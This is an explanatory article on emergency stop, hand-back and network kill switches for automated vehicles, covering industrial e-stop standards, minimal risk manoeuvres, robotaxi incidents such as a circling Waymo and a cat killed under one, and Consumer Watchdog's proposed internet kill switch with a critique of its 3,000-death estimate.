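# Emergency shutoff switches for automated vehicles and their limits as a safety measure

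## What a shutoff switch in an automated car does

An emergency shutoff switch for an automated vehicle is a physical control, usually described as a big red button, that lets a person stop the car, switch off its automation or cut its internet connection. Some engineers, campaigners and commentators want every self-driving car to have one. Google's 2014 prototype already had a stop button for passengers, and Motional (2021), a developer of driverless taxis, wrote that its vehicles, like those of most developers, have a "red button" that serves as an emergency shutoff.

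The effect of a shutoff button depends on what it is wired to. Consider a passenger in a driverless car at 100 km/h who sees it drifting towards a barrier and presses the button. If the button is wired to the driving computer, it only sends a message that the computer still has to act on. If it is wired to a relay in the computer's power supply, the computer loses power while the car keeps rolling. If it is wired to the mobile-data modem, the car loses its internet connection and carries on towards the barrier. All three buttons look alike to the passenger. Motional explained what its button is for, but not how it is wired.

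Some developers have connected the red shutoff button only as an input to the main driving computer, with no independent mechanism behind it. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) list this among the mistakes they had seen in *Other Autonomous Vehicle Safety Argument Observations*. They were concerned about "fail-active" failures, in which the computer malfunctions but keeps issuing commands. The fault that makes someone reach for the button may then also keep the button from working.

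### Who drives, and how commands reach the wheels

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts cars into six levels of automation. At level 0 a human does all the driving. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs no one to take over, because it stops by itself if it cannot go on. It drives only within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city in fair weather, which engineers call its operational design domain. A level 5 car would drive without such limits.

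For a shutoff switch, the important division is between automation levels 3 and 4. Up to level 3, a person sits in the driver's seat with a wheel and pedals, and in most cars with driver assistance, pressing the brake pedal already switches the assistance off. From level 4 upwards, the only person aboard may be asleep, a child, or in a cabin with no steering wheel.

The part that does the driving is the automated driving system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines it as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis within a given operational design domain. Its work runs along a chain:

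1. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) collect data about the surroundings.
2. The driving computer works out from these data what is near the car and where the car itself is, chooses a path, and turns the path into commands for steering, braking and acceleration.
3. The in-car network, a set of shared data lines, carries the commands to smaller control units at the brakes, the steering and the motor.
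4. Actuators, which are motors, pumps and valves, turn the wheels and press the brake pads.

Steering, braking or accelerating through electronic signals is called by-wire control. In an older car, the driver's foot pushes fluid through a pipe to brake, and the driver's hands turn a shaft to steer. Many cars with a driver's seat keep these mechanical links alongside the electronic ones, so that a human has a second way to control the car. Passengers in a taxi built without pedals or a steering wheel can control it only through a button, a screen or a telephone call.

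A switch can break this chain at any link. A switch close to the actuators works even if everything above it in the chain has gone wrong, but it leaves less equipment for steering the car out of traffic. A button that feeds the computer at the top of the chain keeps the whole system available for a careful stop, but that stop depends on the whole system working.

### Four kinds of switch

"The red button" can refer to at least four different devices, though public discussion tends to treat them as one. An argument for one of these devices often doesn't support the others.

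A hand-back switch turns the automation off and leaves a human driver in charge. It requires an alert person who can drive, seated at working controls. In the EU, fully automated "dual mode" vehicles have a driver's seat as well as a driverless mode. The European Commission allows them to switch between manual and driverless modes only at a standstill, so they cannot legally hand control back to a driver at 100 km/h.

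A shutoff switch removes power or command authority from the automation, whether or not anyone can take over. Cutting power shuts down the driving computer, while cutting command authority leaves it running but blocks its commands to the brakes and steering. Some designs include an independent safe-stop controller, a simple, separate unit that can stop the car without the main driving computer. Without this controller or a human at the controls, nothing controls the car after the switch is used.

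With a stop request, a person presses a button or touches a screen to ask the driving system to bring the car to a stop. The EU regulation provides for something very close to this. It allows for an "on-board operator", a person inside the car who may ask the system to start a stopping manoeuvre but may not drive, while the system goes on performing the driving task. (An ordinary passenger is not automatically an operator in this sense; the role exists only where the manufacturer's safety concept includes it.)

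A network switch physically disconnects the car from the internet and other wide-area networks. It leaves the in-car network connected and does not stop the car, but it cuts off remote assistance, in which the operator's staff advise or instruct a driverless car from a distance.

| Switch | What it stops | What keeps running | Who drives afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-back switch | The automation's steering, braking and acceleration | Motor, brakes and steering | A human driver |
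| Cut-off switch | The automation's power supply, or its authority over brakes and steering | The car's own motion, and any equipment that does not depend on the automation | Nobody, unless a human or an independent safe-stop controller takes over |
| Stop request | The trip | The whole driving system | The driving system, until the car stands still |
| Network switch | Links to the internet and other wide-area networks, including remote assistance | The driving system and the in-car network | Whoever was driving before |

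In 2021, the US Congress mandated technology meant to detect a drunk or otherwise impaired human driver and prevent or limit that person's driving. This technology is often called a "kill switch", but it is different from the shutoff switch in an automated car.

### The emergency stop in industry

The red emergency stop button comes from factory machinery. Its governing standard, *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), defines an emergency stop as a function, triggered by a single human action, that averts or reduces a hazard to people, the machine or the work. It must be available at all times and override every other function. Once someone presses the button, the stop holds until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset alone must not restart the machine.

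Machines can stop in more than one way. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a maker of robot arms, sets out in plain terms:

- Category 0: immediate removal of power.
- Category 1: an orderly, controlled stop, with power removed once the machine is at rest.
- Category 2: a controlled stop after which the power stays on.

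The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same scheme. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*, a trade press article, describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop. The description is fair because nothing controls the direction or speed of the machine's last movements once the power is gone.

The first edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), required an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, both of which end with the power off. Its examples of removing power were switching off an electric motor, declutching the moving parts from their source of energy, and blocking the fluid supply to a hydraulic ram. The 2006 edition kept the restriction, according to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a distributor's summary.

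Shutoff switches rest on the assumption that a machine without power is safe. This is mostly true of a lathe or a conveyor belt, which is bolted to the floor, stops within seconds, and has no fast traffic behind it. The ISO standard allows for exceptions even in factories. Some equipment may have to stay on during an emergency stop, such as braking devices or the magnetic chucks that hold a workpiece in place and may release it if the current fails. The standard also exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce. The assumption is much less reliable for a moving car, because the car keeps its momentum and the traffic around it keeps moving even if its computer loses power.

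Two further rules in ISO 13850 bear on cars, although the standard was written for machinery. The first is that a person must be able to decide to press the button without thinking about the consequences, and the stop itself must not create additional hazards. A factory worker can therefore press the button without first working out what will happen. A passenger who has to wonder whether the car will still steer once the button is pressed does not have an emergency stop in this sense.

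The second rule is that an emergency stop is a "complementary protective measure" and no substitute for other safeguards. It helps only after someone has recognised the danger and acted, while guards and interlocks protect even a worker who hasn't noticed the danger. Applied to automated cars, the rule would mean that a manufacturer cannot make an unsafe driving system acceptable by adding a shutoff switch.

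Manufacturers who follow ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, rate each hazard partly by its controllability, roughly the chance that the people involved can still avert harm. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) suggested that controllability might be zero in a fully autonomous car. They asked whether full emergency controls would be available, whether the passenger would be awake to use them, and how much credit a designer could take for "the proverbial 'big red button'". They also asked whether an independent emergency shutdown system, which doesn't need an awake passenger, could earn such credit in a human's place.

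### Minimal risk manoeuvre and minimal risk condition

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats a robot vacuum cleaner as safe once it is switched off, whereas a moving driverless vehicle may need to slow down gradually and send out warning signals. In robotics, *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) likewise says that a safety-critical system that detects a fault should move to a configuration with limited and acceptable risk rather than simply disable its actuators. It gives the example of a car that pulls over to the roadside.

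EU law defines a minimal risk manoeuvre as driving meant to minimise danger to traffic by stopping the car "in a safe condition". The result is a minimal risk condition, defined as the "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) revised several neighbouring definitions in March 2026 but left these two unchanged.

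A driving system has to start such a manoeuvre when it can no longer perform its task, reaches the limits of its operational design domain or gets stuck. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 possible reasons, including hardware faults, software errors, lost radio connections, flash ice, poor road markings and violent interference by the occupants. A passenger can also trigger a stop by requesting one, and the car can then carry out the same manoeuvre.

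A stop request resembles a category 1 or 2 stop under IEC 60204-1, a controlled stop with the power on until the car stops moving. A switch that shuts off the driving computer is closer to category 0. The comparison is only an analogy, since the standard covers industrial machines, but it shows that two red buttons can work very differently.

Some designs fall between a careful stop on the hard shoulder and a complete computer shutdown. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a system with a main channel and a safety channel that falls back step by step as faults accumulate. In its last mode, a controller only sends braking commands over the car's network and stops the car blindly, as fast as it can. The design assumes that the car is safe as soon as it stands still, just as the factory approach assumes that a machine is safe once its power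 is off. In *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver*, Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues (2024) worked on a more radical proposal that needs no electrical system after the failure. While everything still works, the driving computer keeps presetting a hydraulic or mechanical device with a stopping manoeuvre that suits the current traffic. If the electronics fail, the device blindly carries out the last preset manoeuvre.

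A car that has halted in the middle lane of a motorway at night is stable and stopped, but it is not safe. Kröger and Brettin describe the minimal risk condition as the state with the least risk for the situation at hand, which need not be a safe one. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) similarly says that a safe state keeps risk below an accepted threshold, which a minimal risk condition may exceed. The terminology has begun to change. In May 2026, drafting changes listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a tracker of vehicle regulations, included a proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with the more modest "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table of the planned United Nations rules for driverless systems. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its rules on 24 June, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever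 global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported.

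## The case for a stop control within reach of people

In 2014 Google unveiled a self-driving prototype with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. According to Entrepreneur, its occupants had only a start button and a red "e-stop" button for panic stops, and its top speed was 25 mph (40 km/h). Google planned to build 100 of the cars and said they had no wheel or pedals because "they don't need them", according to The Independent's *Google unveils plans for first self-driving cars*. Nextgov's *Google's New Self-Driving Car Is About to Hit the Streets* (2015) described the finished interior, where a console between the two seats held the window controls, the seat warmers, a big black GO button and a red emergency stop button.

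Several arguments support putting a stop control within people's reach, but they do not all support the same device. For most of them, a device that does less than a cut-off switch would be enough.

### Failures nobody planned for

A driving computer works best in situations its makers foresaw or had data on. Koopman (2023) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that computers are "notoriously brittle" when they encounter something outside their training. He said driverless taxis had run over charged fire hoses, dragged downed power lines along a street and stopped where they blocked emergency vehicles.

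Robotaxis have continued to fail in unexpected ways. In July 2026, Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles because they failed to identify smoke, and a few months earlier its competitor Waymo issued a recall after several of its taxis drove into flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. Waymo had also recalled software in late 2025. By then, Texas officials had documented at least 19 cases of its cars illegally passing stopped school buses, Fortune (2025) reported.

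Engadget also cites an insurance-industry institute's finding that Waymo's cars had roughly 65 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025. There is still a case for a button, because some of the remaining mistakes, such as driving into a flooded road, are fairly obvious to anyone looking out of the window.

In the flood and smoke cases, the computer had misinterpreted the road, but nothing suggests that it had lost control of the brakes or would have failed to respond to a stop request. Such a request would therefore have been enough, and it would have been the better option because the car could still have steered to the kerb.

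A computer that no longer responds to commands is a harder case. In *Here's The Most Obvious, Terrifying Flaw In Google's Self-Driving Car Prototype*, Business Insider journalist Jim Edwards objected less to the missing steering wheel than to the lack of a manual backup. When the brakes fail in an ordinary car, the driver can shift into a low gear, pull the handbrake, steer around oncoming traffic or, at worst, aim for a grassy median. Passengers in Google's prototype could only press the stop button "and hope that it works", even though the car would already be malfunctioning. Edwards preferred the arrangement in aircraft, where the autopilot can fly for most of the journey but the pilots can take over.

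His objection is sound if the button only signals the driving computer, which is the design mistake that Koopman, Kane and Black had seen developers make. It is much weaker against a button with its own line to the brakes, and Edwards did not explain how Google had wired the e-stop.

Alabama's traffic safety website, Safe Home Alabama, proposed something close to the backup Edwards wanted. *U.S. Transportation Secretary Describes the 'Greatest Constraint' to Self-Driving Cars*, a reply to then-Secretary Elaine Chao, recommended keeping all the driver's controls and adding a "kill-switch that instantaneously turns over control to the driver", which the cars' buyers would test. Safe Home Alabama presented the switch as a way to get through the transition without "binary total control" and expected it to be phased out over time.

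This is a hand-back switch, which returns control to a human driver. When the computer doesn't follow commands, the switch works better than any stop button if a capable driver is at the wheel, because the driver can still steer. It doesn't help a blind passenger in the back of a taxi or a twelve-year-old on the way to school, who are among the people driverless cars are supposed to serve.

Advocates of a button can also point to the industry's own practice. If Motional thinks its driverless vehicles need a red button, a passenger may reasonably ask for one too. But when Motional wrote in a headline that "anyone" could press the button, it meant its employees. Most of the post describes an internal ticketing system of the same name, which staff use to report hazards ranging from unwanted driving behaviour to dangerous power tools. Filing a ticket does not automatically halt anything; it alerts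 a team to investigate. Motional's statement is evidence that developers see a use for a physical shutoff, but not that they want to give the public one.

### The car that kept circling

The best-known case of a passenger who wanted to stop a driverless car was mild. In mid-December 2024, Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur from Los Angeles, was taking a Waymo from Scottsdale, Arizona, to the airport when the car began driving in circles around a car park. He filmed the episode, and the Los Angeles Times reported it in January 2025 in *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport*.

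Waymo noticed the problem without Johns having to call for help, and an employee spoke to him through the car's system, Bacon reported for CNN in *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles*. She told him that the car might have a "routing issue", that staff could not control it and that he needed to use the app. Johns wanted her to deal with it. "This problem is between you and the car, not my phone," he later told Lake (2025), in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*. The employee then said she was trying to pull the car over, and two screens in the cabin showed that it was "temporarily pausing" the ride and "finding a spot".

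Johns counted eight circles and thought the problem took five to seven minutes to solve, but he still caught his flight. Waymo put the delay at about five minutes. It told the Los Angeles Times that the car then drove him to his destination, that he did not pay for the ride and that the company had since fixed the glitch.

Waymo's cars accept stop requests, and the car website The Autopian pointed out that Johns had a "Pull Over" button both in the app and on the rear-seat screen. Its writer concluded that Johns was never really trapped, since he had not pressed the button and the car stopped within seconds of his asking the employee to stop it. In *Going in circles*, by contrast, Smiley, a former corporate director of AI, wrote that the stop button "seemingly didn't work" and asked why. But neither the Los Angeles Times nor CNN reported that Johns had tried the button, so the case is poor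 evidence that stop requests fail.

Johns's ride is better evidence that a stop control can be present and still not be within reach. He worked in AI and had ridden in a Waymo before, yet he sat through several minutes of circling without using the button. Waymo's *In-car features* tells riders to find the pull-over option on the in-car screen under cabin preferences, a heading that also covers temperature, legroom and audio. Few people would think to look there while getting dizzy. ABC13's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025) quoted Johns considering a worse solution, wondering whether he would have to jump into the driver's seat by the tenth loop.

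Smiley's practical demands are sound, even though her interpretation of the incident is not. She wanted a reliable button for stopping the ride and getting out, a second button for emergency help, and a way to stop the car without an internet connection. In her view, a button that needs the internet or stops working when the car loses power would be a serious design flaw. Using a phone to stop the car adds other weaknesses, since the phone can run out of battery or slide under a seat, and the passenger may not be the person who booked the ride.

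These arguments support a physical button wired into the car, but not cutting off the computer, because a button on the console can send a stop request just as well as a menu on a screen can. The circling case suggests that the request should be allowed to mean "stop here". A car that has lost its way in a car park may be slow to find a suitable place to pull over, and at the speed the car was circling, stopping on the spot would have harmed nobody.

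### Emergencies the car does not notice

The sensors a car uses to drive are aimed at the road, so a passenger may know about an emergency long before the driving computer detects it. Smiley mentions strokes, heart attacks and assaults. A reader commenting on the blog post *Can a passenger stop a self-driving car?* (2024) was concerned about fire and wanted every self-driving car to have one red button, accessible to any passenger, that stops the car and then slightly opens all the doors.

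A stop control is clearly right for a fire, because the passengers need to get out and almost any place to stop is better than a burning cabin. But a passenger with chest pains on a motorway may be better off if the car drives to a hospital than if it stops on the hard shoulder. The same goes for a woman in labour (one gave birth in a Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025, as Fortune reported). Such passengers need a help button or a way to change the destination more than they need a stop. An unconscious passenger can't press anything, so other people have to judge from outside, and they often get it wrong. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off on the way home and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right.

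People outside the car may also need the stop control. Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a shop cat named KitKat went under a Waymo that had stopped on 16th Street in San Francisco to pick up passengers. Surveillance footage described by Mission Local (2025) shows the cat under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds. A woman crouched by the wheel and tried to get it out. She backed away a couple of feet, and within seconds the car drove off and killed the cat. Waymo had first said that the cat "darted" under the vehicle as it was pulling away. Missy Cummings, head of a robotics centre at George Mason University, said that such cars lack "object permanence", whereas a human driver who had seen the cat go under the car would have understood that it was still there.

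The footage came out on 5 December. The same day, Lauren Weinstein, who runs the PRIVACY Forum mailing list, asked in *Autonomous cars are the wet dream of fascist billionaires* (2025) what would have happened if a child had been under the car. Two hours later, his *By LAW, autonomous vehicles need an external EMERGENCY STOP button!* (2025) called for a law requiring every vehicle that drives itself without a safety driver to have an obvious emergency stop button that people can reach from the outside. The button should work when the car is stationary or moving slowly. Weinstein argued that apps and phone calls take so long that "by then it will often be too late", whereas anyone can bang on a human driver's window and shout.

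Weinstein conceded that standing in front of the car would probably have immobilised it safely, though people were scared to do so. This weakens his claim that there is no way to stop these cars, but standing there is hardly a satisfactory alternative to a stop control. A woman reaching for an animal behind one of the wheels can't also stand in front of the bumper, and a safety measure should not require people to block a car with their own bodies.

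His proposal fits the incident well. Twenty-five seconds is enough time to find and press an obvious button, and the car was already stopped. A stop request would have saved the cat, as long as it held the car in place until somebody released it, as a factory emergency stop does.

If the rescuer has to crawl under the car, however, there is a good argument for a cut-off switch. A stop request leaves the software running, and that software has just failed to identify why someone is kneeling beside the wheel. A mechanic who reaches into a press wants the power off and locked off, no matter how good its controller is. A parked car with its brake on is also much more like a factory machine than a moving car is, so the usual objection to cutting off the automation, that nobody is left to steer, hardly applies.

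Firefighters and police have a similar need when they work around a crashed or confused robotaxi. In July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to robotaxi operators about what it called a clear pattern of interference with emergency crews. Stumpf's *Public Trust Is Earned* reports that the agency's examples included cars driving directly into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. An external button would let a firefighter stop a slow-moving taxi before it runs over a hose. It would not help an ambulance crew stuck behind a stopped taxi, because they need the car to move. Texas has addressed the problem through operator licensing and mandatory emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

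There is a good reason to make any control for responders a physical one. Chemello (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem*, warned that the touchscreen in Tesla's robotaxi might not work for a firefighter with gloved, sweaty or dirty hands, or after a crash has damaged the car.

### Feeling in control

The remaining argument is that people would be more willing to ride in automated vehicles they could stop. Edwards thought that almost everyone would like to be able to grab the wheel or hit a brake pedal if the machine went wrong, and that regulators would be slow to allow cars without that option. The claim is plausible, but the research addresses it only indirectly. Tanevska and Winkle (2025), in *I don't like things where I do not have control*, ran a large online study of how a car's autonomy affects the people who deal with it and which features of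 the interaction matter most for their trust, a much broader question than whether a stop button makes people more willing to ride. *Experiencing Urban Air Mobility* (2023), a study of simulated air-taxi flights, cites an earlier proposal that "perceived controllability" can increase acceptance. The experiment itself varied whether a crew member was on board and what information passengers received during the flight, not controllability.

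The word "perceived" also weakens this as a safety argument. A button that passengers believe in would reassure them whether it was wired to the brakes, the driving computer or nothing. Acceptance is a reason to make the control visible and easy to understand, but it doesn't determine what the control should do. If the button does less than passengers think, it may even persuade them to ride in a car they would have been right to avoid.

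### Accidental and malicious presses

If a frightened passenger can use a stop control at once, a child or a drunk passenger can too, and badly placed luggage could press it by accident. One reader of The Autopian asked for a button that stops the car immediately, rather than one that asks it to pull over when safe. Another replied sarcastically that this would be ideal for "hysteria prone passengers" on freeways and bridges.

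The harm from an accidental press depends on what the button does. Waymo's riders can cancel a pull-over request, so a mistaken tap delays them by a few moments. An abrupt stop is more serious. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by Engadget and based on US workplace-safety data, test drivers at Waymo and Zoox suffered dozens of injuries in 2025, including sprains and whiplash from sudden stops. Zoox contractors also told TechCrunch that the company's software sometimes shut down and brought the car to a sudden and dangerous halt. A passenger who pressed a cut-off switch by accident might cause roughly the same kind of stop.

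Malicious presses are a particular worry with Weinstein's external button because people already stop robotaxis to bother the passengers. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men who blocked a car in San Francisco by standing in front of it while they asked the woman inside for her phone number. In Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, Waymo advises riders who feel threatened to contact the emergency services or its support staff through the app or the in-car screen.

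A harasser can already stop an automated car by standing in front of it, but he has to stay there to hold it. If the car had a stop button on the outside, he could press it and walk round to the passenger's door, even when acting alone. If the button held the car until someone reset it, the passenger could not ride away.

The simplest remedy is a cover that has to be lifted or broken. It would prevent most accidental presses by suitcases and elbows, but it would delay a harasser by a second at most. It is also hard to reconcile with the factory standard's rule that a single human action should trigger an emergency stop, since lifting the cover adds a second action.

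Limiting the speed at which the button works is a stronger safeguard. Weinstein's proposal included such a limit, so nobody could use the external button to stop a car in fast traffic. A designer could apply the same idea inside the cabin by letting the button cut off the automation at walking pace but only send a stop request above it. An accidental press on the motorway would then lead to an orderly stop. The drawback is that the passenger has no cut-off switch above walking pace, so if the computer fails to carry out the request at 100 km/h, Edwards's complaint applies in full.

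Trains have had emergency handles within reach of every passenger for generations, and railways discourage misuse partly by posting notices that threaten a fine. A robotaxi company is well placed to do the same, because it knows who booked the ride and its cars have many cameras. A fine would probably deter pranksters, but not someone intent on an assault. On many newer trains, the driver can also override the handle long enough to avoid stopping in a tunnel. In a driverless car, the driving system would have to make that decision, so a passenger who pulled the handle would only be requesting a stop.

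Even with a cover and fines, someone must still decide who should be able to release the car after a person outside has stopped it. If the passenger can release it, a woman facing harassment can escape, but a passenger who is late for a flight could also run over someone under the car. If only the person outside can release it, a rescuer is safe, but a harasser could keep the car stopped. The operator's staff could decide using the cameras, but the rescuer and the passenger would then have to wait for a remote employee, and Weinstein wanted the button to remove that dependence.

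## The case for a switch that disconnects the car from the internet

Smiley wanted robotaxi passengers to have a stop button that works without the internet. A network switch goes further and takes the car itself offline. *Kill Switch*, published in July 2019 by the Los Angeles campaign group Consumer Watchdog, makes a detailed argument for such a switch. It concerns "connected cars" rather than automated vehicles. People drive connected cars themselves, but the cars have a mobile-data link for features such as remote starting, live traffic reports and software updates. By the group's count, about 50 million were on US roads, a fifth of all cars. The group thought that widespread self-driving was "years or decades away" and that connected cars were the more immediate danger.

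The argument still matters for automated vehicles. The driver of a connected car can at least notice that something is wrong and try to stop the car, but a driverless taxi has no driver to intervene if an attacker gains control of the brakes and steering.

### A shared network and a 50-cent switch

Consumer Watchdog worked for five months with car-industry engineers, 20 of them according to *Safety Group Says A 50-Cent 'Kill Switch' Curbs Security Risk* (Ohnsman, 2019). The engineers stayed anonymous because they could have lost their jobs, so readers cannot judge how representative they were. But their main claim is about wiring, which outsiders can check, and Consumer Watchdog supported it with a diagram from Toyota's technical documentation.

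The head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen that runs the music and navigation, connects to the mobile network. In most connected cars it also connects to the CAN bus, the shared data line that links the engine, the brakes and other critical parts. Engineers developed the CAN bus without security in the 1980s, when an attacker would have needed physical access to the car. An outsider who takes over the head unit may therefore also be able to reach the brakes. In 2015, two researchers shut down a Jeep's engine on a highway from miles away.

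The engineers worried most that an attacker could hit a large part of a fleet at once, because millions of cars run the same software and share its flaws. Nobody had done so by 2019, and the well-known car hacks up to then were demonstrations by people who meant no harm.

Some carmakers put a gateway between the head unit and the CAN bus to let only authorised messages through. Consumer Watchdog dismissed this, arguing that more software means more flaws to find. That seems too hasty, because an attacker has to defeat two devices instead of one, which the group conceded takes a more sophisticated attack.

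Consumer Watchdog proposed a "kill switch", a device costing 50 cents or less that would let any driver physically disconnect the car from the internet. With about 17 million new cars a year in the United States, the parts would cost the industry about $8.5 million a year. The group asked carmakers to commit to the switch by 31 December 2019 and wanted legislators and regulators to require it if they did not.

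The group described two different devices as the switch. In some passages, it disconnects the car from the internet and other wide-area networks by disabling the modem. In others, it disconnects the internet from the safety-critical systems, leaving the head unit online and cutting only its link to the brakes and engine. A driver who disables the modem loses streaming and live traffic reports and, in the EU, might also lose the automatic emergency call after a crash, which new car models have had to offer since 2018. Cutting only the link to the brakes and engine preserves all of these, so the second device is better for safety, provided that it cuts the link completely.

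### After the deadline

Ohnsman pointed out that carmakers had already set up a centre for sharing information about cyber threats in 2015, before the report, and were working with the Department of Homeland Security and NHTSA. Three weeks after the report came out, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA to ask what it was doing about security flaws in connected cars. *Senators Press NHTSA on Dangers of Internet-Connected Cars* (2019), by the privacy group EPIC, quotes their concern about the lack of public information on such flaws. EPIC had called for national safety standards.

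Later rules make manufacturers responsible for cybersecurity rather than giving drivers a switch. United Nations regulations 155 and 156 require manufacturers to strengthen cyber protection, control software updates and monitor incidents. The British Transport Secretary told a parliamentary committee in May 2026 that the government had recently written both into domestic law (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses*, 2026). In the United States, a Senate committee advanced a Connected Vehicle Security Act in July 2026, according to the Substack newsletter energysecurityfreedom (*Your EV and Even Your Combustion Car Can Be Shut Off Remotely*).

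A manufacturer's duty should make successful attacks rarer, while a switch lets drivers disconnect the car if the manufacturer has failed or they don't trust it. Hackaday, a website for electronics enthusiasts, complained that drivers who wanted to go offline had to search through software menus that differ from make to make, or start pulling fuses.

### Separating the two networks

Consumer Watchdog preferred what engineers call an air gap to the switch. Its "best fix" was to leave no electronic connection between the parts that use the mobile network and the parts that move the car. An attacker who took over the head unit could then control the music but not the brakes, however many flaws the unit had.

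An air gap also has a practical advantage over any switch because, like the guards on a factory machine, it doesn't need anyone to operate it. It protects drivers who have never heard of car hacking, and it works during the hours before anyone knows about an attack.

The group recommended a switch as an interim measure because separation would be slow. It estimated that redesigned cars would take four to five years to reach showrooms and that it would take about 18 years for half the cars on the road to have the new design. The group wrote that taking every car off the mobile network in the meantime would be even simpler and safer, but it evidently considered the switch a more practical demand.

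Completely separating a car's safety systems from its head unit would prevent some warnings from working. One Hackaday reader said his car turns down the stereo to sound a collision warning, and beeps from the rear left speaker when there is an obstacle behind the car on that side. These warnings need data to pass from the safety systems to the head unit. Other readers replied that the data only has to flow one way. One of them wrote that aircraft have long used links that physically cannot carry anything back from the passenger systems to the flight controls. This answer is convincing as long as the hardware enforces the direction, since an attacker may be able to change a restriction that exists only in software.

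A one-way link is harder to build into an automated car because remote assistance only works if messages from the operator's staff can reach the driving computer, which also commands the brakes. A designer can narrow the channel, for example by letting staff approve a route the car has proposed but never send a braking or steering command, but the channel still leads to the computer that drives the car. Driverless fleets can therefore use only a weaker form of the "best fix", which strengthens the case for being able to cut the link.

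### The estimate of 3,000 deaths

Consumer Watchdog warned that an attack during the rush hour could kill about 3,000 people, roughly as many as died on 11 September 2001. Its calculation assumes an attacker who spends weeks or months infecting cars with malicious software that lies dormant until a set time. The attack comes at 4 pm Pacific time on a weekday, when about 19 million vehicles are on American roads. Brakes and airbags fail together. The group then made four assumptions:

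- The malicious software has reached 80% of the vulnerable cars.
- At the moment of the attack, 7% of cars are on the road.
- Of the infected cars on the road, 80% crash.
- One crash in 200 is fatal, the ordinary rate in the United States.

If 7% of vulnerable cars are on the road during an attack, 80% of those are infected, 80% of the infected cars crash, and one person dies for every 200 cars that crash, the attack would cause about one death for every 4,500 vulnerable cars. A top carmaker sells around three million cars a year in the United States. If the attack affected one model year from such a carmaker, 210,000 of the cars would be on the road, 168,000 of those would be infected, about 134,000 would crash, and about 670 people would die.

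The group reached its estimate of 3,000 deaths by changing the last step of the calculation. It argued that disabled airbags, deliberate steering into danger and overstretched emergency services could raise the toll to one death per 1,000 vulnerable cars. That is one death in about 45 crashes instead of one in 200. Such a rate is conceivable for cars without brakes or airbags, but the group gave no calculation for it and called it only "reasonable to assume".

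The same figures also give a total of 3,000 deaths without that assumption if the attack reaches more cars. Carmakers do major redesigns only every four to six years, so several model years may share a flaw. At the ordinary death rate, 3,000 deaths would require about 13.4 million vulnerable cars, or four and a half years of one large carmaker's sales.

The infection rate is the weakest of the four assumptions. The attacker would have to infect 80% of the cars over several weeks without the carmaker or any security researcher noticing. If someone raised the alarm when 10% of the cars were infected, and the attacker struck immediately, the estimate of 670 would fall to about 84. The calculation also counts each crashing car as a separate accident, although two infected cars that hit each other cause only one. An estimate of "hundreds, possibly thousands" would have been fair, and would still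 have justified a 50-cent part if the part prevented those deaths.

In this scenario, the switch would save only people who had kept their cars disconnected since before the infection. The attacker uses dormant software and triggers it at a single moment so that nobody has any warning, and going offline does not help a driver whose brakes have already failed. The death toll is therefore a much better argument for separating the networks than for the switch.

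### Restarting traffic after an attack

Consumer Watchdog argued that the switch would be most valuable after a cyberattack, when it would help get traffic moving again. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US air traffic stopped for several days while the authorities introduced new security measures. The group argued that making hundreds of millions of connected cars safe could take months, and that food and other necessities would not reach people in the meantime. If every car had a switch, drivers could disconnect from the internet and start driving again.

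Disconnecting a car from the internet stops an attacker from sending it new commands, but it does not stop malicious software already aboard that is set to act on a certain date. Consumer Watchdog's own scenario allows for both software that waits for a command and software that waits for a date. A car infected with the second kind could be offline for a week and then lose its brakes on the motorway.

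The group's report supports a partial reply. Cars from different makers differ enough in hardware and software that an attack on one make would probably fail on the others, and no maker had as much as 20% of the US market. More than four-fifths of cars would then be free of the malicious software after the first attack. Their owners could use the switch to guard against a similar attack on their own make, unless attackers had already infected that make too. The infected cars would have to stay parked until a mechanic replaced their software. A switch could shorten the standstill considerably, but it would not keep the group's promise to restore traffic "with the flip of a switch".

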